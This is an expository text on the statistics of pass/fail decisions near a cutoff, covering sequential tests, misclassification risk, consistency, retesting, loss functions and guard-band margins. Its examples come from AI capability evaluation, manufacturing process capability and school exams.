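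Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, took this idea much further with the *sequential probability ratio test*, in which the tester checks after every task whether the evidence is strong enough to decide.

The tester first chooses two hypotheses, one on each side of the cutoff. For the 80% requirement, these could be a true success rate of 75%, at which the system should fail, and one of 85%, at which it should pass. The range between them is the *indifference zone*, where the tester would accept either decision. The tester also chooses the acceptable risk of error at each hypothesis, here 5%.

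The second step is to keep a running *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the 85% hypothesis explains the results so far than the 75% hypothesis does. It starts at 1. A solved task is more likely under the 85% hypothesis, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.85/0.75, or 1.13. A failed task multiplies it by 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. One failure therefore cancels about four successes. After s successes and f failures, the ratio is

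$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.85}{0.75}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.15}{0.25}\right)^{f}$$

In the third step, the tester accepts the system if the ratio reaches 19, rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise gives it another task. The number 19 comes from the 5% risk. An 85% system is at least 19 times as likely as a 75% system to produce any given series of results that ends with a ratio of at least 19. An 85% system should produce such a series 95% of the time, so a 75% system can produce one at most about 5% of the time.

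When the number of tasks solved is plotted against the number tried, the two limits are parallel straight lines. The test ends with a pass once the number solved is at least 4.6 tasks above 80.3% of the number tried, and with a failure once it is at least 4.6 tasks below. After 100 tasks, for example, a score of 85 is a pass, 75 is a failure, and anything from 76 to 84 means the test continues. The number solved eventually crosses one of the lines, because its random variation keeps growing while the gap between them stays the same.

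If a system is far from the cutoff, its count of solved tasks soon crosses a decision line. For a system that solves 95% of tasks, the count gains about 0.15 on the centre line with each task tried, so it needs about 32 tasks to gain 4.6. For a system at 80%, the count hardly drifts from the centre line, so crossing takes longer and depends on chance. The table gives the average test length by Wald's approximation, which is slightly low because it ignores how far the count overshoots the line on the last task.

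| True capability | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 60% | 23 |
| 75% | 78 |
| 80% | 134 |
| 85% | 89 |
| 95% | 32 |

A fixed-size test with the same 5% risks of error at 75% and 85% needs about 170 tasks, whatever the system's capability. The sequential test therefore saves about half the tasks on average when the true capability is 75% or 85%, and more when it is below 75% or above 85%. According to a theorem by Wald and Wolfowitz, which Coad presents, no test with equal or smaller risks of error needs fewer tasks on average at either 75% or 85%.

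Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for an idealised version in which evidence accumulates continuously. When the error risks are equal under the two hypotheses, the average saving in this version is always between 36% and 75%. It is 51% for risks of 5% and 58% for risks of 1%. The upper limit can't be reached in practice, since even a 72% saving requires an error risk of about two in a trillion. When the two risks are very small and very unequal, the saving can almost disappear under the hypothesis that takes longer to test. This could matter where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

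Sequential testing also follows the square-root rule. Doerks and colleagues show that the sample size of a fixed test and the average sample size of a sequential test both grow with the inverse square of the distance between the hypotheses. Narrowing the indifference zone from 75–85% to 77.5–82.5% halves this distance, which would make either test about four times as long.

Exact calculations also show that tests take longest on average when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. Causey (1985), in *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau report, examined a test of whether a defect rate is 1% or 7%, with error risks of 5%. The test takes 62 items on average when the true rate is 1%, 73 when it is 2% and 35 when it is 7%. Single tests can run much longer, so Causey cut them off at 369 items, which almost none would reach. A variant by Lorden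 uses converging decision boundaries instead of parallel ones, so every test ends by a known point. It lowers the average at 2% to 71 items, but raises it to 67 at 1% and 38 at 7%.

The long tests near the cutoff don't produce reliable decisions. After an average of 134 tasks, the system at exactly 80% still passes a little under half the time, much as it would on a test of fixed size. The score at the end of a sequential test is also a biased estimate of true capability, because the tester stops when the results are unusually good or unusually bad. Coad describes estimation after such a test as a difficult problem, so a tester who also wants to publish a capability score may do better to measure it on fresh tasks.

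## Misclassification, reversed decisions and repeated tests

Suppose a system scores 82 out of 100 against the 80% cutoff, so it passes. The probability that this decision is wrong depends on which of several meanings of "wrong" the tester has in mind. The table gives normal approximations.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a system that truly solves 78% pass a test of 100 tasks? | The true capability | 31% |
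| How likely is it that the system that scored 82 is truly below 80%? | The score, and what was plausible before the test | 30% |
| How likely is it that this system fails a fresh test of 100 tasks? | The score, and what was plausible before the test | 36% |
| What share of all tested systems get the wrong decision? | How their true capabilities are spread | 8%, if they are spread evenly from 60% to 100% |

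The 31% is a false-accept probability, read off the acceptance curve. It is the chance that a system with a given true capability gets a passing score. A tester who has a score of 82 needs to know the chance that the system's true capability is below 80%. That chance is 30%, and its closeness to 31% is a coincidence. If the system had scored 90, the false-accept probability would still be 31%, but the chance that its true capability is below 80% would be less than 0.1%.

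Reasoning from a score to a true capability requires a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each true capability was before the test. A flat prior treats them all as equally plausible. The true capability then lies around the score in roughly a bell curve, with the standard error as its spread, and Jiang and Yang give the chance that it is below the cutoff as

$$P(\theta < c \mid \hat\theta) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\hat\theta}{SE}\right)$$

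The standard error at a score of 82 is 3.8 points, so the cutoff is about half a standard error below the score. This gives a 30% chance that the true score is below the cutoff. An exact calculation with a flat prior gives 34%.

A fresh test has its own sampling error, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large as that of a single score, or 5.4 points. This gives a 36% chance that the second score is below 80, close to the exact figure of 35%. A failure on the second test would not prove that the first decision was wrong, because a good system can fail the second test.

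### What was plausible before the test

Testers often know more than a flat prior assumes. Suppose that similar systems have averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A system that scores 82% then has a 15% chance of truly being below 80%. If similar systems have averaged 75%, with the same spread, the chance is 58%, so the system is more likely than not to be below the requirement even though it passed. The chance of failing a fresh test changes less, from 26% with the first prior to 55% with the second.

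Measurement scientists make the same distinctions. JCGM (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, uses *specific risk* for the chance that a particular accepted or rejected item was misjudged, and *global risk* for the chance that an item picked at random from production will be misjudged. In its example, a factory makes resistors that must have a resistance between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms, and about 90% of them do. The factory checks each one with a fast meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms, and accepts readings from 1,499.82 to 1,500.18 ohms.

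Out of 100 resistors, on average, the factory accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. The global risk of a false accept is therefore 1%. But the factory accepts about 10% of the bad resistors, and about 1.2% of the accepted resistors are bad. A resistor that reads exactly 1,500.18 has a 16% chance of being out of limits. The chance would be 31% with a flat prior, but it is lower here because the factory knows that most of its resistors are well within the limits.

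Any of these numbers could appear in a report as "the risk of a false accept". JCGM's glossary defines the global risk as the probability that "a non-conforming item will be accepted", which a reader could easily take to mean the 10%, but the guide's formula gives the 1%.

The global risk depends on the systems being tested, so a test has no single misclassification rate. With 100 tasks and an 80% cutoff, about 8% of decisions are wrong if the systems' true success rates are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, but about 28% are wrong if they are spread evenly between 75% and 85%.

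*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows how easily these probabilities get mixed up. It defines the risk of a decision as the chance that the true Cpk is below the cutoff, given the data. In one of its examples, a process with an estimated Cpk of 1.34 and a standard error of 0.14 passes a cutoff of 1.33, but there is a 47% chance that its true Cpk is below that cutoff.

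Jiang and Yang check their predictions by simulation, but they compare them with a different quantity, which is how often repeated samples from the same process give an estimate below the cutoff. For a process with a true Cpk of 1.40 measured on 32 parts, that happens about 35% of the time, even though the process meets the requirement. A model that matched this reference perfectly would therefore predict how often a process is rejected, not whether it is inadequate. In the paper's factory data, a "failure" likewise means an estimate below 1.33. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that these labels come from the decision rule, not from observed failures.

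### Accuracy and consistency

Educational testers have long had names for two of these ideas. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory* (Lee, 2008) defines *classification accuracy* as agreement between the decisions and the examinees' true scores, and *classification consistency* as agreement between the decisions from two equivalent tests.

For a single examinee, consistency is easy to calculate. Write p for the probability of passing. Two independent tests agree if the examinee passes both or fails both, so the formula in Brennan and Wan (2004), in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments*, is

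$$\text{consistency} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For the 78% system, a 100-task test gives the correct decision 69% of the time, but two such tests agree only 57% of the time. Consistency (how often two tests agree) is lower than accuracy (how often one test is correct) for any system that gets the correct decision more than half the time. The gap is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the decision is correct 75% of the time.

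Agreement between two tests is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The 78% system passes both tests about 10% of the time, so when its two results agree, they are both wrong about one time in six.

Consistency alone doesn't determine accuracy. Decisions about a system that passes 69% of the time are as consistent as decisions about one that passes 31% of the time. For either system, whether 69% of the decisions are correct or wrong depends on which side of the cutoff its true capability falls.

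*Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model* (Lee, 2005) analyzes a state science test that used three cutoffs to sort 4,178 tenth-grade students into four levels. It estimates accuracy at 80.5% and consistency at 72.7%, with 9.6% of students placed too high and 9.9% too low.

Each student took the test only once, so both figures rely on a statistical model. Lee's method treats each student's observed score as the true score. Observed scores are more spread out than true scores, which can make the results look too consistent, but consistency fell only to 72.1% after correcting for this. *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) describes an older method that converts the test into an equivalent number of right-or-wrong questions and estimates how the true scores are spread. On the same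 data, it gives 79.3% for accuracy and 70.9% for consistency, so the choice of model matters little here.

Consistency depends heavily on who takes the test. Lee moved a single cutoff along the score scale, using parts of the same science test, and found that consistency was lowest when the cutoff was at the most common score. A cutoff that nearly everyone passes gives very consistent decisions even if the test is poor. For this reason, testers often also report *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In the four-level example, two unrelated sets of decisions with the same proportions at each level would agree about 37% of the time. The test's kappa is 0.56 because it achieves 56% of the possible improvement over that level of agreement.

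### How often real decisions fall near the cutoff

Jiang and Yang examined this with data on 880 manufactured dimensions, such as lengths and diameters, each measured on 32 parts. For each dimension, they drew 32 values at random from the 32 measurements, with replacement, so some values could appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculated Cpk and compared it with 1.33. They repeated this procedure, called a *bootstrap*, 5,000 times per dimension. Their flip rate is the share of resamples that gave the less common of the two decisions, so it cannot exceed 50%.

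The median flip rate was 0, but the rate was above 20% for 69 dimensions (7.84%) and above 30% for 42 (4.77%). For 32 parts, the uncertain zone extends 0.29 on either side of the cutoff, and 100 dimensions (11.4%) had an estimated Cpk within it.

Jiang and Yang conclude that near-cutoff cases are "common in practice". That is fair for a company making all 880 decisions, but it is an overstatement for a single dimension, since about eight in nine lie outside the near-cutoff zone and at least half never changed sides in 5,000 resamples. The follow-up paper reports the total expected loss when both kinds of error are weighted equally. With a weight of 1 per error, that loss is the expected number of wrong decisions, which is about 29 of the 880, or 3.3%.

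The data don't show any clustering at the cutoff. The number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the width of the band around it: 18 are within 0.05 of the cutoff, 40 within 0.10 and 66 within 0.20. Jiang and Yang suggest that manufacturers may deliberately run processes close to the threshold to save money, but if that were widespread, estimates should cluster around or just above 1.33.

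The follow-up paper nevertheless describes many dimensions as concentrated near the cutoff of 1.33, and notes that the median estimate is 1.325 among the 582 dimensions that passed a test for normality. That median only means that about half of the estimates are above the cutoff and half below. They range from −5.0 to 15.9, and only 2.1% are within 0.05 of the cutoff. All the dimensions also come from one anonymised dataset, which is weak evidence of how common such cases are in other factories.

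### What a bootstrap flip rate measures

Jiang and Yang describe the flip rate as the probability that repeated sampling would reverse the decision. This would hold only if the 32 measured parts represented the process perfectly. The resamples vary around the capability estimated from those parts, and that estimate differs from the true capability by an unknown amount.

For the system that scored 82, resampling its 100 results gives scores centred on 82 with a standard error of 3.8 points, so by the normal approximation about 30% are below 80. Scores on a real second test would be centred on the system's true capability, which is unknown. With a flat prior on that capability, the chance of failing the second test is 36%. By the same calculation, a bootstrap flip rate of 20% corresponds to a 28% chance that a fresh sample reverses the decision. Under these assumptions, the bootstrap flip rate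 equals the chance that the true capability is on the other side of the cutoff, not the chance that a second test would reverse the decision.

Jiang and Yang warn that their bootstrap measures instability given the observed data, not the rate of misclassification in the population. It also cannot detect anything not reflected in the 32 parts, such as a process change the following week.

Brennan and Wan had faced a similar problem with a professional licensing exam taken by 129 people. In 1,000 bootstrap resamples, the new decision matched the original one 93.6% of the time on average. They calculated that two resampled tests would agree with each other 90.7% of the time. An older method that compares two halves of the exam gave 86.5%. Part of the gap may come from the assumptions of the half-test method, but Brennan and Wan warn that the bootstrap may overstate consistency, because a resample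 is more like the original test than a real second test would be.

### Retesting until something passes

Unreliable decisions near the cutoff can be exploited by anyone who is allowed to try again. If each attempt uses fresh tasks and has a probability p of passing, the probability of at least one pass in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A system exactly at the cutoff has a 50% chance of passing each test and an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three. A system with a true success rate of 78% has about a 31% chance of passing a single 100-task test and a 68% chance of passing at least one of three. If a score of 80 counts as a pass, the exact binomial probabilities for the 78% system are higher, at 37% and 75%.

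Allowing retests effectively lowers the cutoff. With three attempts, a system needs a true capability of only about 76.5% to have an even chance of passing, and with ten attempts, about 73.4%. Retesting also makes a maximum cutoff easier to meet. For example, a developer who may release a model only if it scores below 50% on attack tasks could keep testing until it does.

Retests also help systems that should pass. A system that truly solves 82% of tasks passes a single test 70% of the time and at least one of three tests 97% of the time. Allowing retests therefore prevents some false rejections, but it also accepts more systems that should fail. Combining the results differently avoids this. The table compares four ways of using three 100-task tests.

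| True capability | At least one pass | At least two passes | Three passes | One decision on all 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 68% | 23% | 3% | 20% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 82% | 97% | 78% | 34% | 82% |

Pooling the 300 tasks misclassifies both the 78% and the 82% system less often than a majority vote does, because a vote ignores how far each score is from the cutoff. A system that scores 79, 79 and 90 fails by majority vote, although it solved 248 of 300 tasks, or 83%. Pooling only works if the tester counts every attempt. If a supplier reports only the test that passed, the buyer cannot tell whether the system passed on its first attempt or its third.

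A borderline system gains less from retesting on the same tasks than on new ones, because any luck in the choice of tasks carries over to each retest. In Miller's worked example, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance in the model's score. If that model is exactly at the cutoff and takes the same large set of questions three times, it passes at least once about 79% of the time, compared with 87.5% if the questions are new each time.

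### Several cutoffs at once

A buyer may require every dimension of a product to reach a Cpk of 1.33, and a developer may hold back an AI model if its score on any dangerous-capability test crosses the cutoff. If each test is run once, these rules are equivalent, since both allow the product or model to proceed only if every result is on the right side of its cutoff.

Suppose a system meets ten requirements and has a 95% chance of passing the test for each one. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten only 60% of the time. Requiring a pass on every test does give some protection against approving a system that falls short. If the system fails to meet one requirement and has a 31% chance of passing that test, with the other nine unchanged, it passes all ten 20% of the time.

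Repeating a test has opposite effects under the two rules. Under "must pass all", a supplier who fails on one dimension can often retest without fixing anything and submit the new result. Under "any crossing triggers action", a later score on the safe side does not cancel an earlier crossing, so each extra test is another chance to trigger the action. The table shows the probability that the system proceeds.

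| System | Each test run once | One retest after a failure | Each test run twice, any crossing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all ten requirements | 60% | 98% | 36% |
| Fails to meet one of them | 20% | 52% | 4% |

Two organisations could therefore use the same tests and cutoffs and reach very different decisions, depending on what they do with a second result.

These calculations assume independent tests, but tests often share errors. An engineer may measure several dimensions on the same 32 parts, and an AI developer may run several tests with the same prompts and supporting software. When errors are positively correlated, passes tend to occur together, as do failures. The system that meets all ten requirements would pass all ten tests more than 60% of the time, or 95% of the time if the errors were perfectly correlated.

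The effect is larger at the cutoff. Suppose a system is exactly at the cutoff on all ten tests, and half the variance of each score comes from an error that all the tests share. The system passes a test when the shared error and the test's own error add up to more than zero. It therefore passes all ten only if the shared error is larger than every test's own error with its sign reversed. Each of these eleven values is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of passing every test is one in eleven, or 9%. If the tests were independent, it would be one in 1,024.

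Correlation also makes additional tests less useful as a safeguard. A false accept is very unlikely if a dangerous model must score below the cutoff on ten independent tests to be released. It is more likely if the tests share a large part of their error, because the same chance error can push all ten scores below the cutoff.

The factory data do not show how much this matters for whole products. About 4.8% of the dimensions had flip rates above 30%. If these dimensions were scattered at random, 62% of products with 20 dimensions would have at least one, but the share would be much smaller if they were concentrated in a few badly controlled products. Jiang and Yang treat each dimension separately and list dependence between dimensions as a limitation. The expected total is 29 wrong decisions in either case, because correlation affects how errors cluster without changing their average number.

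## What a wrong decision near the cutoff costs

A count of wrong decisions treats accepting a system that solves 79.9% of tasks the same as accepting one that solves 70%. A buyer who needed 80% would never notice a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points but would soon notice one of 10. The benefit or harm from a system changes gradually with its capability, so a system just below the cutoff is almost as good as one just above it. Tests often make wrong decisions only near the cutoff, so these errors may be harmless.

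### When loss grows with distance

Suppose that a wrong decision costs the distance d between the true capability and the cutoff, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Accepting a 77% system then costs 3 percentage points, or three solved tasks in every hundred. The chance of a wrong decision is Φ(−d/SE), so the expected loss is

$$E(\text{loss}) = d\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{SE}\right)$$

*How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) uses the same expression for a planner who tests two treatments on some people and gives everyone else the one that did better. A larger difference between the treatments increases the loss from a wrong choice but makes that choice less likely. The expected loss is zero at the cutoff, where a wrong choice loses nothing, and nearly zero far from it, where wrong choices hardly ever happen.

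The expected loss peaks in between. If x is d/SE, the expected loss is SE times xΦ(−x), which is largest where Φ(−x) = xφ(x), with φ(x) being the height of the bell curve at x. The solution is x ≈ 0.75, where the decision is wrong 23% of the time and the expected loss is 0.17 standard errors. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proves that the loss also has a single peak in a related choice between two treatments, without assuming a bell curve.

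With 100 tasks, the expected loss from a wrong decision peaks at about 0.7 percentage points of success rate, when a system's true success rate is about 3 points from the cutoff. The table gives normal approximations for systems that should fail the 80% requirement.

| True capability | Chance of passing, 100 tasks | Expected loss, 100 tasks | Chance of passing, 400 tasks | Expected loss, 400 tasks |
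|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 49% | 0.05 points | 48% | 0.05 points |
| 79% | 40% | 0.40 | 31% | 0.31 |
| 78% | 31% | 0.63 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 77% | 24% | 0.71 | 8% | 0.23 |
| 76% | 17% | 0.70 | 3% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 1% | 0.15 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the peak loss, and it reduces the total loss over many systems even more. If true capabilities are spread evenly around the cutoff, wrongly classified systems are on average 0.63 standard errors from it, or 2.5 points with 100 tasks. Quadrupling the tasks halves both the number of wrong decisions and this average distance, so the total loss falls by three quarters.

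Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, propose making a medical trial large enough to keep the expected loss below ε, which could be the smallest difference that matters to patients. For the 80% requirement, about 50 tasks keep the expected loss to roughly 1 point, whatever the system's true capability. A limit on the error rate is far more demanding, since deciding correctly 95% of the time about a system 1 point from the cutoff takes 4,330 tasks.

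### What the argument takes for granted

Even without a sudden jump at the cutoff, a small drop in capability can make results much worse. An off-centre process makes about 33 bad parts per million at a Cpk of 1.33 and about 62 at 1.28. Whether the second process is "almost as good" depends on whether the customer cares about the 29 extra bad parts per million or the near doubling. Because bad parts increase so quickly as Cpk falls, the expected number of extra bad parts peaks more than 0.75 standard errors below the cutoff. For a sample of 32 parts, the peak is at a Cpk of about 1.15, a full standard error below. Small drops also compound when an AI system must complete several tasks in a row. If each of ten steps succeeds independently 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 10.7% of the time. At 78% per step, it succeeds 8.3% of the time, which is more than a fifth less.

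The argument also depends on the cutoff being in the right place, because errors at the cutoff are harmless only if accepting and rejecting are equally good there. Suppose the buyer sets the cutoff at 80% but would be better off rejecting anything below 85%. A system at 82% then passes a 100-task test 70% of the time. Accepting it loses 3 points, so the expected loss is 2.1 points. With 400 tasks, it passes 85% of the time and the expected loss rises to about 2.5 points, because the longer test applies the misplaced cutoff more accurately.

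A small loss per task can add up to a large one. If the buyer runs a million tasks, a success rate 0.7 percentage points lower means 7,000 more failures.

A wrong decision does little harm when a system's *true capability* is near the cutoff, but the tester sees only a score, and a system that scores near the cutoff may have a true capability some way from it. Expected loss is highest for these borderline scores. With a flat prior, a system that scores exactly at the cutoff, 80 out of 100, has an expected loss of 0.4 standard errors, or 1.6 points, whichever way the tester decides. With 25 tasks instead of 100, the expected loss is 3.2 points.

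Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, calculate the most that a second, equally precise study could cost and still be worth running before a decision. This break-even cost is highest when the first estimate is imprecise and close to the cutoff. They applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each. As the argument predicts, most of these decisions would have cost little to get wrong, but a few with noisy estimates would have cost much more. The median break-even cost was only about $3,500, and a $500,000 follow-up study would have been worthwhile for just three programmes. For one programme in Nepal, whose very imprecise estimate was a tenth of a standard error from zero, the break-even cost was $6.8 million.

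### When every error costs the same

Jiang and Yang instead assume that every false accept carries one fixed loss and every false reject another, however close the process is to the cutoff. They mention gradual losses but set them aside to keep the method easy to interpret and apply. In *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function*, van der Linden and Mellenbergh had already used losses that grow with distance from the cutoff to set pass marks for educational tests.

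If each error costs K, the expected loss is

$$E(\text{loss}) = K\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{SE}\right)$$

The expected loss is largest right beside the cutoff, where it is K/2, and more testing does not reduce it there. For K = 1, the expected losses equal the pass rates in the table above. By this measure the 79.9% system is the worst case, while with gradual loss it is nearly the best.

Wrong decisions often cause both a fixed loss, K, and a loss that grows with d, the distance between true capability and the cutoff. When the total loss is K + d, the expected loss is largest at the cutoff if K exceeds 1.25 standard errors, and further out if K is smaller. That threshold is equivalent to 5 points of capability with 100 tasks and 1.25 points with 1,600. As tests get larger, the gradual part of the expected loss shrinks and any fixed part comes to dominate.

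The loss from a wrong decision can vary with distance from the cutoff even when the decision is all-or-nothing, as when a supplier gets a contract or a developer switches on safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million a year at any level of capability, and the harm they prevent grows gradually with capability. A sensible cutoff is the capability at which they prevent $10 million of harm a year. A developer at that point neither gains nor loses overall by switching them on, so a wrong decision there costs nothing, even though it determines whether the developer spends $10 million.

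A fixed loss requires something more, such as a cost that arises only because the decision was wrong, or one that whoever set the cutoff did not count. Jiang and Yang list contract violations and recalls after a false accept, and delayed launches and needless engineering investigations after a false reject. Some of these losses do jump at the cutoff. For example, a contract that promises a Cpk of 1.33 is in breach at 1.32. Recalls presumably depend on how many parts are bad, so they belong with the gradual losses.

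School exams provide better evidence of a step in outcomes at the cutoff. Machin, McNally and Ruiz-Valenzuela (2020), in *Entry through the narrow door*, studied English 16-year-olds whose marks in a national English exam were close to the boundary for a grade C, 180 out of 300. Students on either side had done equally well in tests at age 11. Yet just reaching a C raised their chance of starting an upper-secondary course within three years by 6.4 to almost 9 percentage points, and their chance of entering higher education by 2.5 to 4 points. There was no such jump at the boundaries for B, A or A*, where colleges and employers had not attached consequences to one more mark.

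This was not simply one student's gain at another's expense, because most students of this ability go on to such courses and places are not rationed as they are at elite institutions. But outcomes do not always jump at a cutoff. Machin and colleagues cite a US study that found no gain in earnings from barely passing a high-school exit exam.

For AI systems, the law can make the consequences change sharply at the cutoff. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" before they go on the market. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Act gives no number, and that whoever picks one is deciding how much harm to tolerate. A provider whose system falls even slightly short of that number can't sell it in the EU.

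### Two identical systems

Suppose two companies license the same AI model and each offers it to a public agency under its own name. The agency requires a success rate of 80%, and the model's true success rate is 79%. The agency tests each product on a different random set of 100 tasks. It approves one product, which scores 82, and refuses the other, which scores 77. Two such tests lead to different decisions 48% of the time.

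If an agency wrongly approves a system that is one point short of its requirement, the agency's users are hardly worse off. If it also refuses an identical product from another company, that company can't say it deserved approval, because the agency judged its product correctly and its rival's wrongly. Its complaint is that the agency treated two identical products differently. Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, describes people immediately on either side of a cutoff in similar terms, as "virtually indistinguishable".

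Giving both companies the same chance of passing, as in a fair lottery, does not justify treating them differently. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose between equal bidders when there is only one contract to award, but the agency could have approved both or refused both, and it never told the companies that they were entering a lottery. Other customers will also take the result as evidence that one product is better and may pay more for it, and in this case that false belief does more damage than the missing percentage point.

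*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds that the plain cutoff rule has the lowest worst-case average loss, but that its loss varies a great deal from sample to sample. A planner who also wants to avoid large losses does better by splitting the population. When the estimate is 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, one such rule treats 94% of people instead of everyone. The agency could likewise divide its order between the two companies.

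A decision that a second test would reverse almost half the time is also no use for settling a dispute, because the refused company will ask for a retest and a sceptic will ask for one of the approved product. Publishing the scores helps. Scores of 82 and 77 on 100 tasks differ by less than one standard error of the difference, so they are compatible even though the two decisions contradict each other. English colleges have the same problem with exam grades. Machin and colleagues point out that colleges don't routinely receive a new student's exact mark, so they can't easily tell who just missed a C and might need only a little help.

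Defenders of cutoffs answer that a line has to be drawn somewhere and that moving it would only change which cases are borderline. Shepard recounts a similar dispute in education, where Gene Glass argued that every method for setting a pass mark is arbitrary. James Popham replied that a judgement need not be capricious, and several others added that flawed standards are better than none. Shepard agrees that flawed standards are better than none only if someone would make pass/fail decisions anyway and the standard's benefits outweigh the harm from misclassification. The agency probably meets the first condition, because it must decide whether to buy a product.

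Calling the cutoff a convention helps the defenders justify the approval but not the refusal. If the agency would have been just as happy with 79%, approving a 79% product did no harm, but refusing the other company served no purpose.

Crossing a cutoff also doesn't have to change the consequences sharply. In criminal law, as Eisenberg notes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, a tiny difference in harm or culpability can change a punishment drastically. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares gradual consequences to a dimmer switch. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021) adds that they can reduce the risk of error from a slightly misplaced line. An agency could scale payments with performance, for instance. Other decisions are harder to make gradual, such as publishing a model's weights, which a developer cannot do by degrees.

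The most serious objection is that a cutoff can affect how capable a system suppliers choose to build. Near the cutoff, one more point of true capability raises the chance of passing a 100-task test by about 10 percentage points, while at 95% it adds almost nothing. With 400 tasks, the gain near the cutoff is about 20 percentage points, so a better test gives suppliers even more reason to aim close to the cutoff. If a supplier that could have built a 90% system stops at 82%, users lose 8 points, more than ten times the largest expected loss from sampling error on 100 tasks. Counting wrong decisions would miss this loss, because passing the 82% system is the correct decision.

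How often suppliers behave this way is an open question. The evidence that people respond to a known threshold is clearer in schools. Machin and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and New York that found exam scores had been raised to get past the threshold. This is harder in England, where a committee sets the grade boundaries only after the exam. But schools there can pay about £40 to have a script marked again, and they request this most often for students who have just missed a C.

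## Safety margins and a third verdict

A tester who would rather refuse a good system than accept a bad one can demand more than a score at the cutoff. The usual way is to add a *margin*, also called a guard band, of k standard errors:

$$\text{accept if}\quad \hat\theta \ge c + k\,SE$$

The plain cutoff rule is the case k = 0. Since the estimate equals the true capability plus SE times a standard normal number Z, a system passes when Z is at least (c − θ)/SE + k. The acceptance curve is therefore

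$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-c}{SE}-k\right)$$

For a system exactly at the cutoff, the first term is zero and the chance of passing is Φ(−k), which is 50% for k = 0, 10% for k = 1.28, 5% for k = 1.645 and 1% for k = 2.33. This chance does not depend on the number of tasks, so a tester can choose the risk before deciding the size of the test. Systems below the cutoff are less likely to pass.

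With 32 parts and a cutoff of 1.33, the standard error of an estimated Cpk is about 0.18. A k of 1.645 adds 0.29, which raises the pass mark to 1.62. With 100 tasks and an 80% cutoff, the standard error is 4 points, and the same k raises the pass mark to 86.6%, which rounds up to 87 tasks.

These figures use the standard error of a system exactly at the cutoff. Jiang and Yang, who develop the margin rule for Cpk in their second study, calculate it from the estimate instead, which gives pass marks of about 1.69 for Cpk and 85.8% for success rates. Their method is too lenient for success rates because it would pass a score of 86, which a system at 80% reaches on 8% of tests. The same system reaches 87 on only 4.7% of tests. Their method works better for Cpk, since an off-centre process exactly at 1.33 reaches 1.69 about 6% of the time but reaches 1.62 nearly 10% of the time. Exact pass marks,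 like those from Pearn and Lin's programs, avoid the problem.

### Choosing the size of the margin

As Jiang and Yang point out, several established procedures are this same rule with k chosen on different grounds.

One option is to require that a *lower confidence bound* reach the cutoff. The bound is the estimate minus k standard errors, and with k = 1.645 it lies below the true capability in 95% of repeated tests. This is equivalent to the margin rule, which requires the estimate to be at least k standard errors above the cutoff.

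A tester can also cap the probability that the true capability is below the cutoff. With a flat prior, that probability is Φ((c − θ̂)/SE). It is at most 5% when the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above the cutoff, so a 5% cap gives the same pass mark as a 95% lower bound.

The third route starts from costs. Suppose that a false accept costs λ times as much as a false reject, and write p for the probability that the system is below the cutoff. Accepting then has an expected cost of λp, and rejecting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Accepting is the cheaper choice when λp ≤ 1 − p, or

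$$p \le \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

This is a cap on p, so it too translates into a value of k.

| Cost ratio λ | Highest acceptable p | k | Pass mark, 80% cutoff, 100 tasks | Pass mark, Cpk of 1.33, 32 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 80.0% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.84 | 83.4% | 1.48 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | 85.1% | 1.56 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 86.6% | 1.62 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 89.3% | 1.74 |

Jiang and Yang suggest a ratio of 20 or more for safety-critical parts, 5 to 10 for mass-market consumer products and about 1 for cosmetic features. By the table, anyone who requires 95% confidence out of custom is treating a false accept as 19 times as bad as a false reject, whatever the product.

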